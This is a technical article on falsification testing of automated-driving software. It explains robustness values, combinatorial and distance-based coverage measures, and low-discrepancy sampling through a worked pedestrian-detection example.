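# Coverage and stopping criteria for falsification searches over scenario parameter spaces

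## The search problem and a worked example

Falsification tests a system by searching for a case in which it breaks a stated requirement. In automated driving, the system is the car's software, and the requirement might be that the car never comes within half a metre of a pedestrian. To search for such a case, a program simulates the same stretch of driving repeatedly with different weather, light and traffic. A run that breaks the requirement is called a counterexample, and engineers can replay it to look for the cause and fix it.

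Falsification fills a gap between formal verification and road testing. Formal verification proves mathematically that no failure exists, but it needs a model that people can reason about, and a neural network with millions of weights rarely provides one. Road testing is expensive and seldom exposes the system to rare dangers. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that treat the system as a black box, so the tester chooses an input and observes what happens without assuming anything about the inside. The survey distinguishes falsification from finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Those two tasks need a probability model of what happens on the road, but falsification can work without one because its goal is to find any failure.

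### Scenarios and parameters

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) supplied most of the vocabulary for describing the search space. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a car following a truck round a motorway curve. A logical scenario describes it with quantities, such as the lane width, the radius of the curve and the positions of the two vehicles, and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario fixes one value from every range, and only concrete scenarios can run in a simulator. Because the ranges are continuous, a logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, which together make up its parameter space. Recent work such as *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) adds an "abstract" level between the functional and the logical, but "logical"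 and "concrete" have kept their meanings.

A logical scenario always covers less than the sentence it came from. The literature review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao et al., 2021) assumes this on the ground that nobody can list every factor that matters. Even the most thorough search over five parameters gives no information about a sixth that the engineers left out, such as dirt on a lens.

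The parameters in such a search are semantic, meaning that each represents something in the world, such as the weather, the light, or a pedestrian's clothing or movement. A search over pixel changes would instead alter individual pixels in the camera image. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) prefers semantic parameters because the failures they expose could easily arise in reality.

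### One turn of the search

The search program picks a concrete scenario and passes it to the simulator, which builds the scene and renders what the car's camera would record. The perception software looks for pedestrians in the image, the planning software decides whether to brake, and the simulator moves the car and everything else forward by a fraction of a second before rendering the next image. This cycle repeats until the run ends. Since each decision changes the next image, the test evaluates the whole car rather than the detector alone. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which sudden glare hides a vehicle for one frame, but the tracking software will very likely keep track of the vehicle, so no harm follows.

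A scenario describes only the traffic, so a separate rule or program, called a test oracle, determines after the run whether the car passed. A further calculation gives the robustness value, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not. Its size is the margin. The search program stores the parameters with the result and picks the next scenario. Purely random search does not use the stored results, while the "active samplers" in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) use them to steer towards further counterexamples.

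Every search has a limited budget for runs. Peltomäki and Porres (2025), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, express it as a limit on computing time or on the number of tests. They describe the method as sound but not complete: any failure it reports really does violate the requirement, but it can miss failures. No algorithm can remove that limitation in general. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, point out that whether such a system meets its specification is undecidable, so no procedure can answer the question for every system, and nobody can determine the exact minimum of the robustness value over all possible behaviour. To find a failure, a search needs only a robustness value below zero, not the minimum.

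### Turning a requirement into a number

A pass-or-fail result gives a search little guidance. Two passing runs look alike even if one car stopped ten metres short of the pedestrian and the other narrowly missed them. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, showed how to measure this difference for requirements written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities behave over time. Their opening example is a rule that a signal which drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Two signals satisfy the rule, but one does so only barely and fails when a little noise is added.

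Take the requirement that the gap between car and pedestrian never falls below 0.5 m. In temporal logic it reads "always (gap ≥ 0.5)", and the translation works from the inside out. The condition in the brackets becomes a margin at each moment, gap(t) − 0.5. "Always" becomes a minimum over the whole run, because a condition that must hold at every moment is only as secure as its worst moment:

robustness value = minimum over t of [gap(t) − 0.5] = smallest gap in the run − 0.5

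If the gap shrinks from 9 m to 0.8 m and then grows again, the robustness value is 0.3. If it shrinks to 0.2 m, the value is −0.3. Contact means a gap of zero and a value of −0.5, the lowest on this scale, so a light touch and a full-speed impact score the same.

Of the remaining connectives, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, "not" reverses the sign, and "eventually" takes the maximum over time. When a requirement combines different quantities, such as a minimum distance and a speed limit, "and" compares metres with kilometres per hour. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with larger magnitudes can then dominate the result. They also note that the value can be non-smooth, which makes it hard to minimise. *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of STL* lists several averaged and smoothed versions that researchers have proposed for this reason.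 Peltomäki and Porres use a different scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every violation the value 0, so it discards how bad the violation was.

The computed minimum over t can be too high, because a simulator records the gap only at intervals and the true minimum may fall between two samples. At 20 samples a second, a car travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) moves 0.56 m between samples, so the recorded minimum can exceed the true one by up to about 0.28 m, more than half of the required margin. At 100 samples a second, the possible error shrinks to about 6 cm. Fainekos and Pappas derive general conditions under which a verdict on the samples also holds for the continuous motion.

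### A published search

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a search of this kind and then used its results in track tests. Their car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed, paused and walked on. They varied three parameters: the delay before the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before the pause (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds). They sampled 1,294 concrete scenarios uniformly from these ranges, and 2% broke the requirement. Most of the failures lay in one cluster, but others were far from it, and the team saw no simple relation between the parameters and failure that a few hand-picked tests would have revealed.

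Their oracle recorded a violation unless the centres of the car and the pedestrian were more than 2.5 m apart. This rule is crude because the car's front bumper was 2.1 m from its centre, while its side was only 0.95 m away. A pedestrian 2.4 m from the centre is about to be hit if she is in front of the bumper but has well over a metre to spare if she is beside the door, and the oracle records a violation in both cases. The team saw violations on the track that were not near-collisions.

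The track tests also show that a simulated counterexample establishes a defect only in the simulated car, and that a separate test is needed to find out whether the real car shares it. Of eight real runs of two scenarios that had failed in simulation, five failed, one of them with a collision. Of fifteen runs of scenarios that had passed in simulation, fourteen passed. With only 23 track runs in all, this agreement is encouraging at best. One scenario had a smallest distance of 5.85 m in simulation but 1.94 m in its first run on the track. Repeated simulations of the same scenario also differed. The simulator was deterministic, so the differences came from the driving software or its connection to the simulator.

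### The pedestrian example

Fremont and colleagues could not know which failures their search had missed. Evaluating a search requires knowing the failures beforehand, so the example below uses an invented car and round numbers.

A car with a camera-based pedestrian detector approaches a crossing at 40 km/h, and a pedestrian steps into the road. Five parameters vary: sun elevation, fog density, clothing brightness, the pedestrian's speed and her starting time. Sun and fog are ordinary simulator settings. For example, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes experiments with fog densities of 0, 33.33 and 66.67% and sun altitudes of −10, 23.33 and 56.67 degrees. A camera may respond differently to rendered fog than to real fog. Many studies examine such differences between simulation and reality, and 56 of the 105 perception studies in the review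 *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) concern cameras.

Each parameter is scaled from 0 to 1, where 0 is the lowest value in its range and 1 is the highest. If walking speeds run from 0.8 to 1.8 m/s, a speed of 1.3 m/s becomes 0.5. The parameter space is then a five-dimensional cube with a volume of 1, so the volume of any region is the fraction of the space it occupies. The requirement is the same as above, so the robustness value is the smallest gap in metres minus 0.5.

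The car has two defects, and each produces a failure region, a connected part of the space in which every concrete scenario fails.

| Parameter | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Sun elevation | window 0.1 wide | window 0.1 wide |
| Fog density | window 0.1 wide | window 0.1 wide |
| Clothing brightness | window 0.1 wide | window 0.1 wide |
| Pedestrian speed | any value | window 0.1 wide |
| Starting time | any value | window 0.1 wide |
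| Volume | 0.1³ = 0.001 | 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 |

In region A, the combination of light, fog and clothing prevents the detector from finding the pedestrian at all. The car does not brake, and the ranges of speed and starting time are narrow enough that an unbraked car always comes too close. In region B, elsewhere in the cube, the detector finds the pedestrian late. The car travels 11 m during each second of delay, but it still stops in time unless one particular speed coincides with one particular starting time.

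Both regions are much smaller than the 2% of scenarios that failed in the search by Fremont and colleagues. Region A is one-twentieth of that share, and region B is one two-thousandth. Measuring the regions by volume assumes that every part of the cube is equally likely, but in real traffic some conditions occur together, as low sun and mist tend to on autumn mornings. Menzel and colleagues allow a logical scenario to include probability distributions and correlations to account for this, and with them the probability of either region could be far higher or lower than its volume.

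The tester knows of neither region. She has the five ranges, the simulator, the oracle and a budget.

Suppose one of her tests falls in region A and the car hits the pedestrian, giving a robustness value of −0.5. Anyone with the same set-up can rerun the scenario. This test disproves the claim that the simulated car always meets its requirement, regardless of how she chose it, how many tests she had run before it, or why she stopped there.

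Suppose instead that she runs 500 tests and all of them pass. A car with no defect would give this result, but so could a car with region B alone, or the car she actually has. What she can conclude depends on where in the cube the tests lay and how she picked them, and she can't recover either from the number of tests. Corso and colleagues advise running a search until it finds a counterexample or has "sufficiently covered" the space. Anyone can check whether a search has found a counterexample, but "sufficiently covered" has no definite meaning until someone defines coverage and says how much is enough. A tester who hasn't settled this before she starts may well stop at 500 because her money ran out.

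## Coverage counted in bins and combinations

In their literature review, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of coverage. Exploration coverage is the share of the parameter space that the tests have examined. Failure coverage is the share of all failing scenarios in that space that the search has found. Weakness coverage is the share of the system's underlying defects, with the conditions that trigger them, that the search has found. It refers to the functional scenario, so it also includes conditions that the engineers never turned into parameters.

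Zhang and colleagues consider weakness coverage the most important for a safety analysis, but a tester can measure only exploration coverage directly. Failure coverage is the number of failures found divided by the total number that exist, and the tester would not need to search if she already knew that total. Weakness coverage also depends on a total she doesn't know. She does know the total for exploration coverage, because she chose the ranges that define the space.

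Exploration coverage therefore has to serve as a proxy for the other two, but it can be high while they are low. A search may run a failing scenario and still pass it, for instance if it measures only the time to collision with the vehicle ahead and the collision comes from the side. The logical scenario may also leave out the cause of a failure, for example by letting another car drive only at constant speed. Among the studies that searched logical scenarios with fixed parameters, the review found two measures of coverage: the number of samples and the share of parameter combinations tested. It found no study that checked what its coverage figure meant for real driving.

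### From ranges to bins

A finite set of tests covers 0% of a continuous range, because single points have no width. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) cites Alexander and colleagues' requirements that a coverage measure be a percentage and that 100% be achievable in practice. Dividing each range into bins meets both requirements.

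Suppose the tester divides each of her five ranges into ten equal bins. Per-parameter coverage is the share of these 50 bins that contain at least one test. Ten tests can bring it to 100% if the first uses the lowest bin of every parameter, the second uses the next bin up, and so on. But these tests all lie along one diagonal of the cube, and none combines a low sun with dense fog.

Full-grid coverage counts every combination of bins across all five parameters. With ten bins per parameter, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations, and testing each one once would take about ten weeks at one minute per run.

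A measure between these two is t-way combinatorial coverage, the share of all combinations of bins from any t parameters that appear in at least one test. With t = 2 it is called pairwise coverage. Five parameters with 10 bins each form 10 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 100 combinations of bins, so there are 1,000 pairs of bins to cover. They also form 10 groups of three parameters, each with 1,000 combinations, for a total of 10,000 triples of bins. Each test sets all five parameters, so it covers 10 pairs and 10 triples. Full pairwise coverage therefore needs at least 100 tests, and full three-way coverage at least 1,000.

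The score depends heavily on the choice of measure. The last column below gives the average score for 500 tests drawn uniformly at random, the most the tester could run.

| Measure | Items to cover | Fewest tests possible | Score of 500 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per parameter | 50 | 10 | 100% |
| Two-way | 1,000 | at least 100 | 99.3% |
| Three-way | 10,000 | at least 1,000 | 39% |
| Four-way | 50,000 | at least 10,000 | 4.9% |
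| Full grid | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.5% |

A report that gives "99% coverage" and one that gives "0.5% coverage" could thus describe the same 500 runs.

### How to build a covering array

A covering array is a table with one row per test and one column per parameter, in which every t-way combination of bins appears in at least one row. A common greedy method builds the table by repeatedly adding the test that covers the most missing combinations. With five parameters, early tests each cover ten new pairs, but later ones cover only a few, so the total number of tests is usually above the minimum.

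For some sizes, simple arithmetic gives an array directly. It works with a prime number of bins, so take eleven, numbered 0 to 10. For every choice of two numbers a and b from 0 to 10, write down the test

a, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b

and replace each entry by its remainder after division by 11. Any two entries determine a and b. If the third entry is 7 and the fourth is 9, for example, b must be 2 and a must be 3. Every pair of bins therefore appears in exactly one of the 11 × 11 = 121 tests. The tester has only ten bins, so she replaces each 10 with any bin she likes, and all the pairs she needs are still there. For three-way coverage she chooses a third number, c, and adds 0, c, 4c, 9c and 16c to the five entries before taking remainders, which gives 1,331 tests.

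Each test in an array gives a bin for each parameter, but a simulator needs exact values. In *Scenario Sampling for Cyber Physical Systems using Combinatorial Testing*, Yamada, Eberhart and colleagues use an existing tool, PICT, to choose the bins and then draw a random value inside each one. In their example, each of two obstacles is in front of the car or behind it, and stands still, moves forward or moves backward. There are 36 combinations, but nine tests cover every pair of parameter values. The paper leaves open how well combinatorial testing detects failures in systems with continuous parameters.

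### How full coverage can miss a failure

Region A depends on sun, fog and clothing, each within a window 0.1 wide. If each window happens to match one bin, region A is a single triple of bins, and any test set with full three-way coverage must hit it. A pairwise set of 121 tests would have about a 1 in 10 chance of hitting it. Region B depends on all five parameters, so a three-way set of 1,331 tests would have at best about a 1 in 75 chance of hitting it, even if the bins matched its windows.

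The tester has no reason to expect a match, however. Suppose each window straddles two bins, half in one and half in the other. Region A then extends into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 triples of bins and fills (1/2)³ = 1/8 of each. If she tests each triple once, at a random point inside its bins, each of the eight relevant tests misses the region with probability 7/8. The probability that they all miss is

(7/8)⁸ ≈ 0.34

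About a third of the time, she would report 100% three-way coverage and no failures for a car that fails to detect pedestrians in region A.

By comparison, 1,000 random tests miss region A with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, so the covering array hardly improves on random testing when the bins are badly placed. For a window as wide as a bin, the worst position is half in one bin and half in the next, and the risk falls to zero as the window lines up with a single bin. Choosing random values inside the bins also matters, because if she always used the middle of each bin, a window slightly narrower than a bin could lie between two middles, and repeating the tests would never reveal it.

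She can remove the dependence on luck by halving the bin width to 0.05. Any window 0.1 wide then contains at least one whole bin, wherever it lies, so full three-way coverage with twenty bins per parameter always hits region A. This coverage takes at least 20³ = 8,000 tests. She can then claim that the tests would have hit any box-shaped failure region that depends on at most three parameters and is at least 0.1 wide in each. A reader can check that claim only if she gives the bin width and the value of t along with the percentage.

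### The Scenario Coverage Index

Published coverage scores do not always measure combinations. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a Scenario Coverage Index, which is a weighted average of per-parameter coverage:

SCI = sum over all parameters of weight × (bins tested / bins defined)

The weights add up to 1 and can reflect how much each parameter contributes to collision risk. The experiment used equal weights and five parameters: the car's speed (7 bins), the speed of the pedestrian or cyclist (5), the angle of approach (8), the initial distance (9) and the time of appearance (6). A language model turned written hazard descriptions into simulation code, which was used to test the autopilot built into the CARLA driving simulator. The 1,024 runs produced 127 collisions and covered every bin, giving an index of 1.0.

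The formula measures each parameter separately, so a value near 1 doesn't show that the tests effectively explore the relevant combinations of parameters, although Chandra Shekar and Arab interpret it that way. The longest list has nine bins, so nine well-chosen tests would also score 1.0. The full grid has 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 cells, and 1,024 runs can visit at most 7% of them. In the same paper, the tests covered only 87% of the combinations classed as high-risk. Unequal weights wouldn't help, since the sum would still treat each parameter separately. *WM-Cov* (2026) adds a pairwise term to a similar weighted average, on the grounds that failures often come from interactions between context and behaviour.

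### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Chandra Shekar and Arab also compared three ways of producing scenarios. Hand-written scenarios had an index of 0.68 and included 8 unusual "edge cases", template-based generation had 0.82 and 12, and the language model had 1.0 and 23. The index and the number of edge cases rank the methods in the same order, but there are only three methods, and they differ in much besides coverage. An edge case is also not necessarily a failure.

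Planting faults gives a cleaner test because the experimenters then know how many faults there are to find, which is unknown in a real search. Proma and Alexander (2023) put faults into a simulated car at a road intersection and compared random test generation with generation guided by situation coverage, which aims to include every kind of situation in a defined set. The guided tests were no better at detecting the faults. They limit this conclusion to their own implementation, but it is still a reason not to assume that a higher coverage score means a better search.

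A calculation in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) suggests when guidance should help. It compares spreading tests equally over subdomains, which are parts of the scenario space, with sampling them as often as they occur on the road. If one subdomain contains all the failures, the equal spread does better when that subdomain is rare in traffic, because it gets more tests. When it is common, the equal spread wastes tests on the other subdomains. Roundabouts are an example of the case where equal spreading helps. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), CARLA's ten built-in maps contain only two, so randomly chosen routes will hardly test them, and a bin labelled "roundabout" would expose the gap immediately. The random tests of Proma and Alexander may already have reached the faulty situations often enough to leave little room for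 improvement, though their result doesn't show whether they did.

Pursuing coverage can work against finding useful tests. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) simulated a 99-metre road with one to five pedestrians, ranging from ones who moved at random to ones who planned their approach to the car. Each set-up ran five times for 100 tests. A test counted as "interesting", and ended, as soon as a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. With few pedestrians, the cleverer ones produced more interesting tests. They also produced lower situation coverage, because the tests ended before many situations had arisen, so choosing pedestrians by coverage would have favoured the less useful ones.

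### Covering behaviour instead of inputs

All the bins in the pedestrian example divide up inputs. Over most of the cube, the car detects the pedestrian, brakes and stops in good time, so 1,331 tests with perfect three-way coverage may exercise the same braking decision more than a thousand times. Laurent, Klikovits and colleagues (2023) object in *Parameter Coverage for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems under Uncertainty* that existing criteria do not guarantee that tests exercise the different decisions a driving system can make.

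Their alternative, parameter coverage, has little in common with per-parameter coverage. Its parameters are settings of the driving software, such as a braking threshold or the weight a planner gives to comfort, rather than features of the scenario. The idea comes from mutation analysis, in which a tester changes a program slightly and checks whether the tests detect the change. A scenario covers a parameter if changing the parameter's value changes how the car drives in that scenario. If altering the braking threshold makes no difference in any test, the tests don't cover it, however many weather bins they fill. Because repeated simulations can differ, as they did for Fremont and colleagues, the tester needs several runs before and after each change to tell a real difference from noise.

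This kind of coverage requires access to the software's settings, which an outside tester may not have. It also suits systems with explicit weights and thresholds better than a neural network with millions of them. A related criterion, weight coverage, counts the configurations of a path planner, and *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) similarly questions whether measures designed for one planner carry over to others. For neural networks, some studies use neuron coverage, the share of artificial neurons that the tests activate, but Zhang and colleagues object that it can't show whether the set of scenes is complete.

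*PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) needs no access to the planner. It starts from the car's sensor readings and calculates which part of the surroundings the car could physically reach from its current position and speed. It ignores everything outside that part and reduces the rest to a rough geometric shape. Only a test that produces a new shape raises the score, so a parked lorry just ahead of the car can raise it but one beyond the car's reach cannot. This brings the measure closer to what can affect the car, but someone still has to decide how rough the shape should be, and that decision, like the choice of a bin width, determines which tests count as the same.

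Situation coverage is broader and counts the internal and external situations that a vehicle can face. Of the 26 publications reviewed in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), six used it, eight counted scenarios and twelve counted requirements. Counting requirements shows whether the tests assessed every rule the car must follow, but a rule such as "always keep 0.5 m from pedestrians" could count as assessed after tests on a single sunny afternoon.

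### Who draws the bins

Any coverage score depends on the categories someone chose. For example, De Gelder and colleagues tested whether a database of scenarios covered the recorded driving data behind it. They used drone footage of German motorways, treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the car of interest, and extracted ten kinds of scenario, such as following a vehicle that brakes. About 75% of all moments belonged to at least one scenario. Adding an eleventh kind, "no leading vehicle", would have raised the figure to 100% without any extra driving. The low score was still useful because it led them to the missing category.

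Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, take their categories from a list of 95 types of traffic conflict drawn up for a large study of human drivers. Using an outside list makes it harder to adjust the bins until the score looks good, but a list based on human driving may omit conflicts peculiar to automated cars. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Full Coverage Testing Method for Automated Driving System*, point out that automated systems perform too differently for one fixed set of concrete scenarios to guarantee a fair and complete test of each.

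Another of de Gelder and colleagues' measures requires several examples of each combination instead of one. They paired the ten kinds of scenario with 18 tags, such as a faster vehicle nearby, and found at least ten examples of every pair. If the pedestrian tester likewise tested every triple three times at fresh random points, her risk of missing a badly placed region A would fall from 34% to (7/8)²⁴, or 4%, though 3,000 purely random tests would reduce it to 5%.

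Coverage of continuous parameters can also be measured without bins. *Paracosm* (2019), a tool for programming driving tests, uses combinatorial coverage for discrete parameters and dispersion for continuous ones. Dispersion is the largest distance from any point in the space to the nearest test. One of its case studies has both kinds of parameter and reports three-way coverage with a probability close to 1 and a dispersion of 0.043.

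## Coverage measured by distance and evenness

A score based on bins depends on where someone draws the edges. Dispersion and star discrepancy don't require bin edges because they use the exact positions of the tests. Star discrepancy measures how evenly the tests fill the space.

### Four tests on a square

Dispersion depends on how one measures distance. A convenient choice for a cube is the largest difference in any one coordinate, so two scenarios that differ by 0.1 in sun elevation, by 0.02 in fog density and in nothing else are 0.1 apart. Then

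dispersion = maximum over all points x of (distance from x to the nearest test)

*Anytime Motion Planning on Large Dense Roadmaps with Expensive Edge Evaluations* (2017), a paper on planning routes for robots, describes dispersion as the radius of the largest ball that contains no test. Under the largest-coordinate distance, this ball is a cube whose radius is half its width. A set of tests with a dispersion of 0.05 therefore has at least one test in every cube 0.1 wide, including region B.

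Star discrepancy compares shares with volumes. For every point x = (x₁, …, x_d) in a space with d parameters, take the box that stretches from the origin to x. Suzuki (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal bracketing covers for anchored boxes with applications to star discrepancy*, gives the standard definition, which amounts to

star discrepancy = maximum over all x of |share of tests in the box − x₁ × x₂ × … × x_d|

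The product is the volume of the box. In an example from Dang's slides in *Semi-formal Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a box fills a quarter of the space and contains two of seven tests, so the gap is |2/7 − 1/4|, or about 0.036. The star discrepancy is the largest gap for any such box.

Two ways of placing four tests in a square show how the measures differ. Sun elevation runs along the bottom of the square and fog density up the side. The first layout puts a test in the middle of each quarter, and the second staggers the tests so that no two share a sun elevation or a fog density.

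| Arrangement | Positions (sun, fog) | Dispersion | Star discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | (0.25, 0.25), (0.25, 0.75), (0.75, 0.25), (0.75, 0.75) | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| Staggered | (0.125, 0.125), (0.375, 0.625), (0.625, 0.375), (0.875, 0.875) | 0.375 | 0.359 |

No point of the square is more than 0.25 from a grid test. But a box that extends from the origin to just past 0.75 on both axes contains all four tests and only 56.25% of the area, a gap of 0.4375. The staggered tests leave larger holes in the top left and bottom right corners, but their worst box has a smaller gap. It ends just past 0.625 on both axes and contains three of the four tests and 39% of the area, a gap of 0.36.

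Grids in general behave this way. LaValle (2020) explains in *Relating dispersion and discrepancy* that their points line up with the sides of boxes, so extending a box slightly can take in a whole row at once. Low discrepancy does imply low dispersion, because a large hole is also an imbalance. LaValle's inequality states that dispersion is at most the d-th root of the discrepancy, measured over all boxes with sides parallel to the axes, not only those at the origin. This bound is weak with five parameters. A discrepancy of 0.05 guarantees only that dispersion is at most 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55, and a single test in the middle of the cube already achieves 0.5.

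### Halton, Sobol and Latin hypercube sets

A Halton sequence spreads tests evenly without a grid. Each parameter has a different prime number as its base. Its position in test i is i written in that base, with the digits reversed and placed after a point. With base 2 for sun elevation and base 3 for fog density, the sequence begins as follows.

| Test | In base 2 | Reversed | Sun | In base 3 | Reversed | Fog |
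|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.01 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.11 | 3/4 | 10 | 0.01 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.001 | 1/8 | 11 | 0.11 | 4/9 |
| 5 | 101 | 0.101 | 5/8 | 12 | 0.21 | 7/9 |
| 6 | 110 | 0.011 | 3/8 | 20 | 0.02 | 2/9 |

When the digits are reversed, the last digit of i, which changes at every step, decides which half or third of the range the test falls in. The other digits decide where in that part it falls, so later tests fill the gaps between earlier ones. The pedestrian tester would use the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 as bases, and the larger ones spread the first tests poorly. In bases 7 and 11, the first six tests lie on a straight line, at (1/7, 1/11), (2/7, 2/11) and so on up to (6/7, 6/11).

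If she knows the number of tests n in advance, she can use a Hammersley set, which replaces one coordinate with i/n. *Low-discrepancy sampling methods* describes this as the better distribution when the number of tests is fixed. She can stop or extend a Halton sequence at any time, whereas a half-finished grid may leave half of the cube empty. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017) recommends such sequences when nobody knows beforehand how fine a grid must be, and suggests stopping once the results converge. Convergence is a reasonable signal for an average, but a failure region as small as region B hardly changes an average, so the results can converge long before any test has come near it.

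Sobol sequences use base 2 for every parameter, which avoids the large primes. Each parameter has a list of binary fractions called direction numbers. The binary digits of the test number i determine which of these fractions are added, without carrying, to give the parameter's value. Suppose a parameter's list begins 0.10, 0.11. Test 3 is 11 in binary, so both entries are added, giving 0.01, or 1/4. A standard choice of direction numbers puts tests 0 to 3 at (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/4), one in each quarter of the square. The balance is best when the number of tests is a power of two.

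A Latin hypercube guarantees less, because it spreads tests evenly over each parameter's range but combines the parameters' values at random. To make one with 500 tests, the tester cuts each range into 500 equal slices, puts one test in every slice, and shuffles the order separately for each parameter. The staggered tests in the square form a Latin hypercube with four tests, but four tests along the diagonal also form one, and their dispersion is 0.625.

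Dang gives star discrepancies for three sets of 100 points. A Halton sequence has 0.05, and a Faure sequence, which is related but uses one prime for all coordinates, has 0.048. Points from the C library's pseudo-random function have 0.1. Another random draw would give a somewhat different value, but a factor of two is a real difference in evenness.

A lower star discrepancy doesn't necessarily make a set of points better at finding failures. A 10 × 10 grid on a square has a star discrepancy of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, about the same as the pseudo-random points, yet it hits every square failure region 0.1 wide. If Dang's points also lie on a square, the Faure sequence's discrepancy guarantees a hit only for box-shaped regions with an area above 4 × 0.048 = 0.19, because describing a box elsewhere in the square can take up to four boxes with a corner at the origin. The sequence may hit much smaller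 regions in practice, but its discrepancy alone doesn't guarantee that.

The grid, like any set of tests at bin centres, can miss a band of sun elevations 0.09 wide between two columns, even if the car fails there at every fog density. A Halton sequence or Latin hypercube gives nearly every test a different elevation, so several tests would fall in the band.

### More parameters, more tests

*Improving Efficiency of Sampling-based Motion Planning via Message-Passing Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that a grid of cell centres, known as a Sukharev grid, has the lowest possible dispersion when the number of tests is exactly k^d, where d is the number of parameters and k is the number of values per parameter. The dispersion is then 1/(2k). When the number of available tests falls between these values, a grid leaves some tests unused. For example, with three parameters and 100 tests, it can use only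 4³ = 64 of them.

The pedestrian tester has the same problem with 500 tests. A grid with three values per parameter uses 3⁵ = 243 of them and has a dispersion of 1/6. Using the other 257 can't lower it, even if she rearranges all 500. The 4⁵ = 1,024 points whose coordinates are all 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 are at least 1/3 apart, so each test can be closer than 1/6 to at most one of them. Getting the dispersion below 1/6 therefore takes at least 1,024 tests.

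The number of tests needed to reach a given star discrepancy grows far more slowly with dimension than the number needed to reach a given dispersion. Suzuki proves that for any number of parameters d and tests n, some set of n tests has a star discrepancy of at most 2.3463 × √(d/n), so 5.5052 × d/ε² tests, rounded up, are enough for a star discrepancy of ε. The table compares this number with the fewest tests that can reach a given dispersion.

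| Target | 2 parameters | 5 parameters | 10 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion 0.125 | 16 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Dispersion 0.05 | 100 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| Star discrepancy 0.1 (enough, by Suzuki's bound) | 1,102 | 2,753 | 5,506 |

Doubling the number of parameters doubles the value in the last row but squares the values in the others. The last row is also a cautious estimate, since the 10 × 10 grid reaches 0.0975 with 100 tests. Suzuki's proof shows that good sets exist but doesn't construct them, so a tester still has to pick a known sequence and check it.

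The usual formula for known sequences is little help with that. Barbot, Basset and Dang, in *Generation of Signals under Temporal Constraints for CPS Testing*, give it as an upper limit on star discrepancy of C × (log n)^d / n, where n is the number of tests, d is the number of parameters, and C depends on the sequence and on d. With five parameters, 500 tests and C = 1, the limit is 18.5, which is uninformative because star discrepancy never exceeds 1. The limit drops below 1 only after about 330,000 tests. *A Generalized Faulhaber Inequality, Improved Bracketing Covers, and Applications to Discrepancy* (2020) makes the same criticism of such formulas for sets of moderate size, and suggests comparing a set's measured discrepancy with a multiple of √(d/n). For five parameters and 500 tests, √(d/n) is 0.1.

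This measure of evenness takes work to compute because its definition involves infinitely many boxes. A common method checks a finite list of boxes and adds an error margin. Suzuki shows that for a margin of 0.05, the list needs at least 122,880 boxes with five parameters. Checking that many takes very little computation compared with running 500 simulations. With ten parameters, the list needs at least 3.7 billion boxes.

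Random tests leave somewhat larger holes than a good grid. *Anytime Motion Planning on Large Dense Roadmaps with Expensive Edge Evaluations* reports that the dispersion of random samples shrinks like (log n/n)^(1/d), compared with n^(−1/d) for low-dispersion sequences. For five parameters and 100,000 tests, this makes the dispersion of random tests about 1.6 times as large, ignoring constants.

### Accurate averages and missed failures

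Mathematicians developed low-discrepancy sequences to calculate averages, and the Koksma–Hlawka inequality explains why they work. For a function f on the cube,

|true average of f − average of f over the tests| ≤ V(f) × star discrepancy

V(f), the variation in the sense of Hardy and Krause, measures how much f rises and falls across the cube. Halving the star discrepancy halves the deterministic bound on the error.

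A tester who takes f to be the robustness value can estimate the average margin reliably and still miss a small region where the car hits pedestrians. Suppose the robustness value is 2 m outside region A and −0.5 m inside it. Region A takes up a thousandth of the cube, so the defect lowers the average by only 2.5 mm.

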